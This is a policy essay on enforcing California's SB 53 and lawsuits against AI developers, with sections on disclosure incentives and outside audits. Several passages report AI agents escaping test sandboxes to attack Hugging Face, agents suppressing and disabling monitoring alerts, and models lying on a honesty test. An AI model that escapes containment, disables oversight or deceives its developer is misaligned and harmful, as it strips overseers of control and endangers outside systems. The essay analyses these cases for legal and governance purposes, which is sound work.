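In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's safety framework required. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project said this rating alone obliged the company to add protections against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developer. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had clarified it. It said the protections were necessary only if the model could also work alone for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

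SB 53 had been in force for about a month. The allegation fits the Act's duty to follow the framework better than its ban on false statements about following it, and a suit based on that duty would avoid the good-faith exception.

The Midas Project found a possible violation by comparing OpenAI's published framework with its published system card for the model. This dispute is good evidence for disclosure backed by penalties, because an outsider could do this without leaked records.

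A judge could decide from the text alone whether a High rating was enough to trigger the safeguards. If it wasn't, the judge would also need to know whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone for long periods, which the text couldn't settle. The best evidence on that would probably be OpenAI's own tests.

A vague framework can also protect the company that wrote it, because the company can choose the reading that permits a release. In contract law, judges can resolve an ambiguity against whoever drafted the text. A court might borrow that rule, but a safety framework is not a contract. A later clarification can't change what the framework required on the day of the release, though it may be evidence of what the company meant. The audit that California's legislators removed from SB 53 would eventually have had to flag unclear passages.

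The attorney general doesn't appear to have taken any public action on the allegation.

### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The case is about harm to ChatGPT's users and others rather than the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers. In announcing the suit, his office accused OpenAI of "falsely assuring users it was safe" while disregarding repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. Fortune (2026) reported that Uthmeier also said OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings.

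The warnings are important evidence because they could show what OpenAI knew when it made its assurances, but they would not prove by themselves that the assurances were false. An expert may warn of a danger that the company then fixes, or one that turns out to be small. "Safe" is also vague, and a court might treat some of OpenAI's assurances as puffery and others as claims of fact.

In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General alleges what OpenAI said in public "upon personal knowledge" and everything else "upon information and belief". This is standard legal wording, but it fits the problem Florida faces. The state can easily prove what OpenAI told people but still has to prove that the facts were different.

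The suit has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, fraudulent misrepresentation, negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). Florida must prove that OpenAI knew its statements were false to win the fraud claim, but not to win the deceptive practices claim. Under the deceptive practices claim, it can collect the penalty of up to $10,000 per violation only if OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

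At that rate, Florida would have to prove 30,000 violations to reach the $300 million loss needed to deter the $100 million lie in the earlier example. It could reach that number if a court counted one violation for each misled user, since Uthmeier says ChatGPT reached millions of Floridians. The total would probably be far smaller if the court counted one for each assurance.

Naming Altman as a defendant could matter more than the money. A judgment against him would give executives at other companies a personal reason to check what they publish, but to win one, Florida would have to connect him to particular statements or decisions.

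OpenAI replied that it continuously updates ChatGPT's training to recognize distress, calm dangerous conversations and direct users to real-world help, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026). This answers the charge of carelessness better than the charge of deception, because a company can keep improving a product and still have overstated its safety in the past.

Other states have brought similar cases. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over chatbot harms by mid-November. These suits may clarify what a company can safely say about a consumer product, but they will probably reveal less about statements on biological weapons. A harmed user or their family may have the chatbot conversation that caused the harm, but nobody outside the company has the records of its internal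 tests for weapons risks.

### Four groups against five developers

Public Citizen and the three other groups sued on November 12, 2026, under California's Unfair Competition Law and asked for an injunction. Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under that law, so even a complete victory would not lead to a fine. But an order to change how the companies operate could cost them more than a fine.

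The groups may first have to show that they have a right to sue. The law requires private plaintiffs, but not the attorney general, to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that a doctors' association could meet this requirement by diverting staff time to respond to a health insurer's policy. Advocacy groups that have spent money responding to AI companies could make the same argument.

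Suing five companies together makes it harder to prove that any particular statement was misleading. Each developer writes its own framework and system cards and runs its own tests, so evidence that one misled the public does not show that the others did. A joint suit works better for challenging a practice that all five share.

The case might also test whether private groups can use SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful practices, and California courts often let private plaintiffs use it to challenge violations of statutes they could not enforce directly. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalty. Courts have not settled whether a private group could still obtain an injunction against a statement that violates SB 53.

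The five developers' formal answers were not yet due in early December, because defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit followed the July incident in which agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems.

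In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta challenges assurances that OpenAI allegedly gave the public. The company allegedly said it kept experimental testing under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and sandboxes strong enough to contain the models. A sandbox is a test environment cut off from other systems. These descriptions come from the complaint's introduction and are mostly Bonta's summaries. To decide whether OpenAI misled anyone, a court would need the company's exact words and the dates it used them.

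The table sets out what the state alleges about each subject and how OpenAI might respond. The defenses are hypothetical.

| What OpenAI told the public, as the state describes it | Evidence that it was misleading | A possible defense |
|---|---|---|
| Its sandboxes could contain the models | Agents escaped and attacked outside systems | "Secure" does not mean that escape is impossible |
| It watched the tests constantly | It ignored or missed signs of escape for weeks, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later | Monitoring was running but failed to recognize the danger |
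| It disclosed 27 incidents | It admitted more than 80 to investigators | The two counts used different definitions or dates |

The claim about constant oversight may be the easiest to test, because it describes something that either happened or didn't. Logs could show whether a person or a monitoring program was watching, what alerts the program raised and who read them. If there were long stretches when neither was watching, the assurance was false whether or not any agent escaped. If monitors were watching but missed the signs, the parties would have to argue about how good monitoring must be to count as "oversight".

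The number of escapes proves little unless we know exactly what OpenAI promised and, if the promise was about reliability, how many sessions were run. Suppose OpenAI had claimed that its sandbox held in 99.9% of test sessions. Eighty escapes in 100,000 sessions would be a failure rate of 0.08%, which is consistent with the claim, but eighty in 1,000 would be 8%, which contradicts it. If OpenAI had instead promised that a model could not escape at all, a single escape would make the promise false.

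An assurance that might have been reasonable in early 2026, given what OpenAI knew then, would be harder to defend if OpenAI repeated it in July, after agents had begun to escape. Bonta alleges that the warning signs appeared in the weeks before the attack, so the state's strongest examples would be assurances that OpenAI made or repeated during those weeks. He also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and testing its models, although it used them in the models it released. A reader who knew only about the safeguards on released models could have wrongly assumed that they were also in place during testing.

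Bonta draws partly on OpenAI's own publications. Boone reports that in early October the company disclosed that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These publications support the claim that oversight was weak, but they do not prove that OpenAI knew this before the July attack, because it learned at least some of what they describe afterward.

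### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but admitted to more than 80 when speaking to investigators.

Whether the lower figure misled anyone depends on how OpenAI presented it. Saying "We have identified 27 incidents" would be false if the company already knew of 80. A report on only the 27 incidents that affected outside companies could be accurate if OpenAI explained that choice. OpenAI might say, as Exxon did about its two cost estimates, that the two counts had different purposes. It might add that it included minor escapes in the count for the attorney general but not in the public one.

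OpenAI's account of the damage raises a similar question. OpenAI said the July incident did not affect customer data, Xinhua reports, but Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, but someone who read only OpenAI's statement might think that no company's customer data had been accessed.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, argued that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He said the company had worked extensively and transparently to understand and address the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards. If other labs have the same problem, OpenAI's testing may look more reasonable by comparison. But that would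 not make an assurance of strict control true, and a company that knew the whole industry was struggling to contain its agents would have had more reason not to give one.

### The dispute over the subpoenas

Bonta opened his investigation in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. In the complaint, he accuses OpenAI of answering with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to people outside the company. He says those messages described selected incidents only in general terms, and that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

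Bonta made the same complaint in public, accusing OpenAI of withholding detailed information on dozens of other incidents, Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, describes the state as alleging repeated obstruction. Pusateri told the Associated Press that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to share information.

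The two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI told the state there had been more than 80 incidents, which was more than it had told the public. But a total does not show what happened in each case, which safeguards were running or what employees said to each other. According to Bonta, OpenAI had handed over none of the internal records that would show this.

He sued 47 days after serving the September subpoena. New York had several years' worth of Exxon's internal documents and still lost. California has started with much less. California can demand records during the lawsuit, and a judge can order OpenAI to produce them. But OpenAI can ask the judge to limit those demands, or to dismiss the case before OpenAI has to meet them.

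The delay matters because penalties deter lying better when companies expect investigators to obtain their records quickly. If a large developer can answer a subpoena with blog posts for seven weeks without being punished, other developers may expect to do the same. They will have more reason to fear an investigation if a court orders full disclosure or punishes the delay. However, the state's allegations may prove unfair, since a company can have lawful grounds for redacting security details or objecting to a broad request.

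### Why SB 53 is missing from the caption

The complaint's heading, which identifies the laws at issue, cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The civil penalties that Xinhua lists are also the Unfair Competition Law's $2,500 per violation for each defendant, rather than SB 53's $1 million.

SB 53 could still play a role. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful practices, so the state could use a violation of SB 53 to prove unfair competition without seeking SB 53's own penalty. No such argument appears in the reports by Boone, Lecher, Xinhua and The Straits Times.

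A prosecutor might have good reason to prefer the older laws. SB 53's main ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk, and the July incident fell far short of the Act's threshold for a catastrophe. A false assurance about sandboxes could still violate SB 53 if escaped agents might foreseeably cause a catastrophe, but the state would have to prove this. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state would not need that proof and would also avoid SB 53's good-faith exception.

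SB 53's ban on false statements about following a safety framework has no such threshold. Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated "its own internal policies", but those policies may not appear in the framework OpenAI published.

The remedies also differ. SB 53 provides for a fine, whereas Bonta wants court orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models, along with restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. The civil penalties would again depend on how a court counted violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two OpenAI organizations that Bonta sued would together owe at most $400,000, less than half of one maximum fine under SB 53. If it counted each misled customer instead, the total could reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

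Some press coverage reported that SB 53 did not cover the incident. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, according to the state, the incident did not meet the Act's reporting threshold. That threshold comes from a different rule, which requires developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents. A loss of control counts as such an incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

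An incident can therefore be too small to report even if a company's earlier statements about its safeguards were false. The state's view of the reporting rule does not determine whether OpenAI violated the ban on false statements. Senator Wiener argued after the incident that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI itself wanted the state to strengthen SB 53.

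### Eleven months of SB 53

California does not appear to have announced any penalty or lawsuit under SB 53 by early December 2026, eleven months after the Act took effect. When Attorney General Bonta announced the subpoena, he said that his department was also monitoring AI companies' compliance with California law more broadly (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The department may also be conducting investigations that it has not announced.

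This record doesn't show whether the ban is working. Developers may have made no materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or they may have made some that nobody has noticed. Bonta may also have found violations that he would rather pursue under the Unfair Competition Law. The SEC fined Boeing nearly four years after the company's misleading press release, so even a violation from the first week of 2026 might not lead to a penalty until 2029 or 2030. The state is still working out how to apply the Act, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

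### Evidence that came from an accident

California's strongest evidence came from the July incident and the investigation that followed. Nobody appears to have discovered the weaknesses in OpenAI's oversight by reading its safety statements. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, government evaluators and the companies that agents had breached. Employees exposed more corporate frauds than any other group in the study by Dyck and colleagues, but they seem to have played a smaller part so far. The introduction to Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the danger of losing control of AI, but not on whether the company's assurances were true.

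Hugging Face could detect the attack because it was the victim and could inspect its own systems. If OpenAI's agents had escaped without harming anyone who noticed, the same assurances would have been just as false, but the state might never have investigated them.

The cases may also end without a ruling on any safety statement, because the challengers in each could rely on a rule about conduct instead.

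| Matter | A rule about misleading statements | A rule that does not require one |
|---|---|---|
| Midas Project's allegation | SB 53's ban on false statements about following a framework | SB 53's duty to follow the framework |
| Florida's suit | Deceptive practices; fraudulent misrepresentation | Negligence; strict liability; public nuisance |
| Suit by Public Citizen and others | Unfair Competition Law's ban on fraudulent practices | The same law's bans on unlawful and unfair practices |
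| California's suit | Unfair Competition Law's ban on fraudulent practices | The same law's bans on unlawful and unfair practices; public nuisance |

Bonta has made both kinds of argument. He alleged that OpenAI had "misled and endangered the public" when he announced the suit in the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). In a November 22 newsletter he focused on the danger, writing that the company had disregarded red flags and failed to keep its models secure, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). If a judge agreed that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, the judge could order the company to change it without deciding whether its assurances were false. Such a ruling would punish unsafe testing even by a developer that had described its methods honestly, but it would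 not establish how a court should judge a misleading system card.

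## Does the threat of liability make developers say less or test less?

A developer can avoid punishment for false safety statements by making fewer statements, wording them more vaguely or promising less in its safety framework. It can also skip tests whose results would later prove it knew about a danger. If developers do these things, a law against false statements could leave the public knowing less.

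### Silence

SB 53 bans false statements but not silence, so an executive who talks about catastrophic risk in an interview takes a small legal risk that they could avoid by saying nothing.

Readers debated this in the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety. One commenter wrote that the law's ban on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The commenter thought silence would be safer even with the good-faith exception, especially for people whose views differ from prevailing opinion. Another user, tlevin, replied that the law also requires companies to publish their frameworks and risk assessments, so they can't avoid the subject entirely. The first commenter answered that this requirement doesn't cover podcasts and blog posts.

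Both were right, but about different kinds of statement. According to the text published by AGORA, a large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company defines dangerous capabilities, uses outside testers and manages risks from models it uses internally. A smaller frontier developer has to publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses, so it could avoid mentioning catastrophic risk, and no company has to let its researchers give interviews.

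Large developers have continued to disclose safety problems since the Act took effect. In late 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents could disable monitoring, and Anthropic warned investors about the limits of its safety tests. But nobody has measured how much more developers would have said without the ban.

### What companies disclose after investors sue them

The best evidence on whether liability makes companies say less comes from their forecasts of their own earnings, which are usually voluntary. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2008) examined 827 class actions over corporate disclosure that investors filed between 1996 and 2005. After a suit, companies were less likely to issue a forecast or hold a conference call about earnings. Their forecasts covered shorter horizons and less often contained numbers, and the numerical ones gave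 wider ranges. The forecasts were about as accurate as before, so the companies had not become worse at predicting their earnings and seem to have decided to reveal less.

Other studies found that companies disclosed more when the threat of lawsuits fell. The 1995 statute that made it harder for investors to sue also created the protection for forward-looking statements known as a safe harbor. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information*, studied 523 computer hardware, software and pharmaceutical companies. After the statute passed, more of them issued forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was largest among the companies most likely to be sued, which suggests the new protection caused it. Forecast errors did not change significantly, so the companies do not appear to have become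 careless.

*Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* reached a similar conclusion about suits that shareholders bring on a company's behalf, usually against its directors. Different states made these suits harder to file at different times, and afterward companies issued more earnings forecasts and wrote longer discussions of their results in annual reports.

But the threat of a lawsuit can encourage companies to disclose bad news. Investors often sue after a share price falls suddenly, alleging that managers hid bad news from them. The accounting scholar Douglas Skinner argued in 1994 that managers could reduce the risk of a lawsuit by warning investors early, and found that managers forecast bad earnings far more often than good ones.

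Billings and colleagues (2021), in *Does litigation change managers' beliefs about the value of voluntarily disclosing bad news?*, tested this idea on 654 lawsuits from 2001 to 2015. They counted companies' good-news and bad-news forecasts separately in the two years before and after each suit.

| Forecast compared with analysts' expectations | Average per quarter before the suit | Average per quarter after | Change |
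|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 0.495 | 0.635 | +28% |
| About the same | 0.908 | 0.835 | −8% |
| Better | 0.448 | 0.356 | −21% |

After being sued, companies issued almost as many forecasts as before (1.83 per quarter, down from 1.85), but they issued more warnings and fewer optimistic forecasts, and the warnings came earlier. This may be partly because they had more bad news to report. Their shares returned −0.9% on average in the year after the suit, compared with 17.5% for similar companies that weren't sued. But the pattern remained when the study compared the two groups and controlled for other influences on disclosure.

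Billings and colleagues also describe two studies of court rulings that reduced the threat of lawsuits. After the rulings, companies issued fewer bad-news forecasts in one study and fewer forecasts of both good and bad news in the other. These results conflict with the finding that companies disclosed more after 1995, so the evidence does not support a general rule that liability makes companies disclose less.

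It would be good if liability led AI developers to disclose more bad news, since a warning about a dangerous model is more useful than another assurance. But Skinner's argument depends on the truth coming out soon. A public company has to report its earnings every quarter, so managers who conceal bad news can usually only delay it. Even so, in 43% of the suits that Billings and colleagues studied, investors alleged that the company had given no warning at all. A developer that says nothing about its model's ability to design viruses may never be found out, so AI developers probably have less incentive to warn early.

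### Vaguer wording

Vague statements are hard to prove false, so a developer might replace "The model solved 12% of the tasks" with "The model performed poorly." SB 53 leaves room for this because it doesn't specify how detailed a large developer's summaries of its results must be.

The good-faith exception gives developers less reason to be vague. A developer that has tested its model sensibly gains little legal protection by withholding the result instead of reporting it honestly, though it may still withhold the result if it fears the cost of defending itself in court.

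Cautious wording can also help readers. Companies that were sued had generally used more optimistic language than companies that weren't, according to a study described in The D&O Diary's *Use of Optimistic Language in Public Disclosure Statements* (2012). The researchers concluded that companies could reduce their legal risk by managing their tone. If a developer replaced "Our safeguards are robust" with "Our safeguards blocked most attacks we tried," readers would lose some reassurance that was probably unwarranted.

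Nelson and Pritchard (2007), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, found that companies at greater risk of lawsuits published more warnings, revised them more from year to year and wrote them in more readable language. When the risk fell, companies kept the warnings. The 1995 safe harbor gave these companies a particular reason to write good warnings. AI developers have a weaker reason under SB 53. Still, a developer that explains the limits of its tests could more easily argue that its conclusions were reasonable.

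### Promises that are hard to break

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so every specific promise in a framework is one they could violate. In August 2025, before the Act took effect, xAI published a framework under which it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Anyone could see the conflict because xAI had published a numerical limit instead of promising only to "consider" the results.

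A developer could satisfy SB 53 with weak protocols. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the Act would even let a company write that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks." That may be an overstatement, because the Act defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks," and the attorney general could argue that a document without protocols doesn't qualify.

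Developers must publish and justify material changes to their frameworks within 30 days, which makes it harder to weaken a framework secretly and gives critics and customers something to respond to. But developers do not have to persuade anyone that the changes are justified, or get the state's approval.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to comply with the law. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework and said its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several laws, and OpenAI still uses its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go further.

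A company that breaks a promise found only in its voluntary policy probably doesn't violate the duty to follow its legal framework. But SB 53's first ban covers any statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so falsely claiming to have followed the voluntary policy could still be unlawful.

Gallagher, of the Midas Project, calls Anthropic's compliance framework "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy because the framework defines risk levels without attaching binding safeguards to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance because the company designed the framework to be easy to comply with.

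OpenAI's document contains both loose and firm language. OpenAI can't break the statement "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts" because it doesn't require the company to do anything. But OpenAI also commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. OpenAI decides what is acceptable, partly through "holistic judgment." The company's legal department oversees changes to the document.

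Companies can have innocent reasons for keeping two documents. OpenAI says its voluntary framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains that the company wanted to keep that policy focused on its most important measures. Separating the documents may also protect ambitious promises, because a cautious lawyer might advise a company to delete the hardest goals from its voluntary policy if they were all legally binding.

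Anthropic weakened its voluntary policy in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, by dropping language implying that it would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low. The evidence suggests that the law did not prompt this change. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, which means he started months before SB 53 contained any rules about safety frameworks. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's main reason was fear of falling behind less careful competitors.

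The revised policy also requires more disclosure. Anthropic now promises a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and publishes a list of safety goals. Williams and Freund initially disliked the revision but came to see it more favorably, partly because of these additions. They still object that Anthropic mostly judges its own progress.

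These examples show how two companies changed their documents, but nobody appears to have systematically compared frameworks and system cards from before and after January 2026. Researchers could count how many promises include a number or a deadline, and use a checklist such as STREAM to score how fully each system card describes its tests. It would still be hard to isolate the effect of SB 53, because reporting was already becoming more detailed and the law began to apply to all the large American developers on the same day, which leaves no similar group for comparison.

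### Tests that could prove knowledge

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a biology test would reveal a danger and force a delay costing $100 million. The test then has an expected cost of $10 million, even if it is free to run. If the law punished only deliberate lies, the developer could skip the test, sincerely call its model safe and owe no penalty.

SB 53 makes it riskier to call a model safe without testing for the danger, because a court might well find the claim unreasonable. But the penalty may be too small. If one in three untested claims led to punishment, each punishment would have to cost the developer at least $30 million to make skipping the test unprofitable. A single fine can account for at most $1 million of that loss. The developer could also skip the test and make no claim about biology.

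The framework limits this option because a large developer must run any test it promises. However, the developer decides which tests to promise and when they are necessary. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 Google updated its Deep Think system, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher reports that Google first said its evaluations of the older model still applied, then said it had run additional ones. The episode shows how much can depend on a company's interpretation of its promise, though it does not show that Google avoided a test.

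A promise that is hard to keep can also affect how a company interprets its results. Karnofsky wrote that under Anthropic's old policy he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities," because admitting to them could have forced the company to pause. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. That policy was voluntary, but a legal duty to follow a framework could create the same pressure.

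Companies can also run a test and keep the results from investigators. IAPP's *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* describes how the retailer Target ran two investigations of a data breach, one for business purposes and one for its lawyers. A court held that the second was privileged, so Target did not have to give it to its opponents. The article suggests a similar approach to red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. SB 53 might not require a developer to publish even a summary of the lawyers' tests if they were not part of its framework.

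The closest evidence that liability can suppress safety research comes from Meta, and it concerns social media and virtual reality more than AI models. In a suit over harm to teenagers, a District of Columbia judge found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove," "block" and "limit" their research to reduce the company's liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. Two former Meta researchers gave similar accounts to the US Senate. Savage (2025) wrote that lawyers had prevented some studies and edited others to obscure their findings. Sattizahn (2025) described bans on analyzing data in ways that might make Meta's products look harmful. Sattizahn added that lawyers had edited nearly all the researcher's own reports since 2021, when the whistleblower Frances Haugen made internal Meta research public.

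Meta disputes the judge's finding and says "no research findings were deleted or destroyed," according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Courts have disagreed on whether investigators may see the lawyers' advice. In June 2026, a federal magistrate judge let Meta keep similar messages private, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). In July, the District's highest court declined to overturn the ruling against Meta because the company had not shown a "clear and indisputable error," the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) reports.

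No comparable evidence has emerged about frontier developers, and nobody has measured whether SB 53 has led them to run fewer dangerous-capability tests. Such a change would be hard to detect. If a lawyer talks a team out of running a test, there will be no score, log or summary, and the employees who proposed the test may be the only people who know about it.

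## What do independent checks add, and can they be combined with liability?

A developer's lawyers may persuade its employees not to run a test, but an outsider with access to the model could still run it. An outsider might also find an honest mistake by the developer. However, checks cost money, and a corrupt or shallow check can make a false claim more convincing.

### Why outsiders can't confirm developers' claims

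*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed how outsiders were assessing frontier AI at the end of 2025. Most had the same access to the models as ordinary users. They could rarely learn the exact conditions of a developer's test, or whether the developer had softened or withheld a bad result. The few with deeper access usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence when these assessors tested, what they tested and what they published.

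The paper proposes audits in which outsiders would see confidential records. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, runs an institute that works on AI verification, so he is not a neutral judge of whether it is needed. But Reed and colleagues also found that even detailed reports left out much of what a reader would need.

The proposal has four levels of audit. The costs are very uncertain estimates.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit could find | What it would miss | Cost |
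|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months with one system and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months of access, with samples of test logs and staff interviews | Sloppy safety work; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
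| 3 | Several years of access to all models and records | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous monitoring, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

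Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

A level 1 auditor accepts most of what the developer says without checking it, so this kind of audit is better at finding honest mistakes than lies. Penalties mainly deter lies and carelessness, so even a cheap audit could add to them by catching honest mistakes. A level 2 auditor would rerun a sample of the developer's tests and read some of the logs, and might discover that the developer had published the lowest of five scores.

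### Checks and penalties compared

A penalty can push a careless developer to test more, but it can't show a careful developer that its conclusion is wrong, as an outside tester sometimes can. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in the United Kingdom and the United States found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then fixed them. They argue that auditors should choose their own measures and elicitation methods, because an outsider who copies the developer's method may also copy its mistake.

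Checks can also happen before any harm, whereas the SEC fined Boeing nearly four years after its misleading press release. But if audits are yearly, a model released in February might not get an outside check until December. An audit's conclusions could also go out of date within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or its safeguards.

An audit produces dated evidence from outside the company, which could help in a later case. Suppose an auditor tells a developer in March that its model has reached the High threshold, and the developer publishes a system card in April saying that it hasn't. The developer would struggle to show good faith. A favorable audit could help a developer whose claim turned out to be false, because the developer could argue that it reasonably relied on the auditor. That argument would be weak if the developer had withheld records from the auditor.

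Cost is a minor objection for the largest companies. A level 2 audit of each of five developers would cost about $5 million, compared with the roughly $2 million a year that California expected to spend to administer and enforce an earlier draft of SB 53. But developers would normally pay for the audits, and Anthropic takes in $5 million in revenue in about 40 minutes.

Leaks are a more serious worry. Auditors could reduce the risk by working on company premises and letting only part of the team see the most sensitive material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects the developer's model and the tester's questions, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues propose that an auditor draw an unfavorable conclusion if a developer refuses access without good reason.

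Auditors also have a conflict of interest that an attorney general doesn't, because the company they judge usually pays them. In other industries, rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An auditor whose only clients were five frontier developers would get an average of 20% from each.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. Insurers would have a reason to inspect developers carefully because they would lose money if they underestimated the risks. This would tie checks directly to liability, but insurers would have this reason to check only for harms their policies covered, and some have begun to exclude AI from their coverage.

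Public enforcers have weaknesses too. They may drop a case when their priorities change, as the SEC appears to have done with SolarWinds.

### What if inspectors checked a quarter of developers?

In the earlier example, a lie was worth $100 million to a developer and one lie in ten led to punishment, so the total loss needed to deter the lie was $1 billion. Now suppose that inspectors also check a quarter of developers, chosen at random, and never miss a lie.

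Of every 100 lies, the inspectors would catch 25. Employees, journalists and others would still expose one in ten of the remaining 75, or 7.5 on average. The detection probability would therefore rise from 10% to 32.5%:

1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.25) = 0.325

In this formula, 0.10 is the chance of catching a lie without an inspection and 0.25 is the chance of an inspection. The chance that a lie escapes both is 0.90 times 0.75, or 0.675, which leaves a 0.325 chance of catching it. The total loss needed to deter the lie therefore falls to $100 million divided by 0.325, or about $308 million.

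Real inspections would miss some lies. The table shows what happens if they find only half, assuming others have a one-in-ten chance of exposing the lies that inspectors miss.

| Share of developers inspected | Detection probability and loss needed if inspections find every lie | The same if inspections find half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10%; $1 billion | 10%; $1 billion |
| A quarter | 32.5%; $308 million | 21%; $471 million |
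| Half | 55%; $182 million | 32.5%; $308 million |
| All | 100%; $100 million | 55%; $182 million |

California's $1 million fine for a single violation is far too small in every row. Inspections make the same fine more effective, but not enough to make up for how small it is.

Inspections would help more if they took place before release and the state could block the release of a model that failed. The developer would then gain nothing from the quarter of lies that inspectors caught, so the average gain from lying would fall to $75 million. The loss needed to deter the lie would fall to $75 million divided by 0.325, or about $231 million.

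Inspecting a quarter of the models would also expose, on average, a quarter of developers' honest errors. In the earlier example of 100 models, developers facing a perfect penalty called 90 models safe, including ten that were dangerous without their developers' knowledge. Inspectors would find an average of 2.5 of those ten, raising a reader's confidence in a model labeled safe from 89% to 91%. Inspecting every model would raise it to 100%, if the inspectors never made mistakes.

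Random selection saves money when there are thousands of companies to inspect, as there are for tax authorities. But there are so few frontier developers that a state could reasonably require an annual audit of each one.

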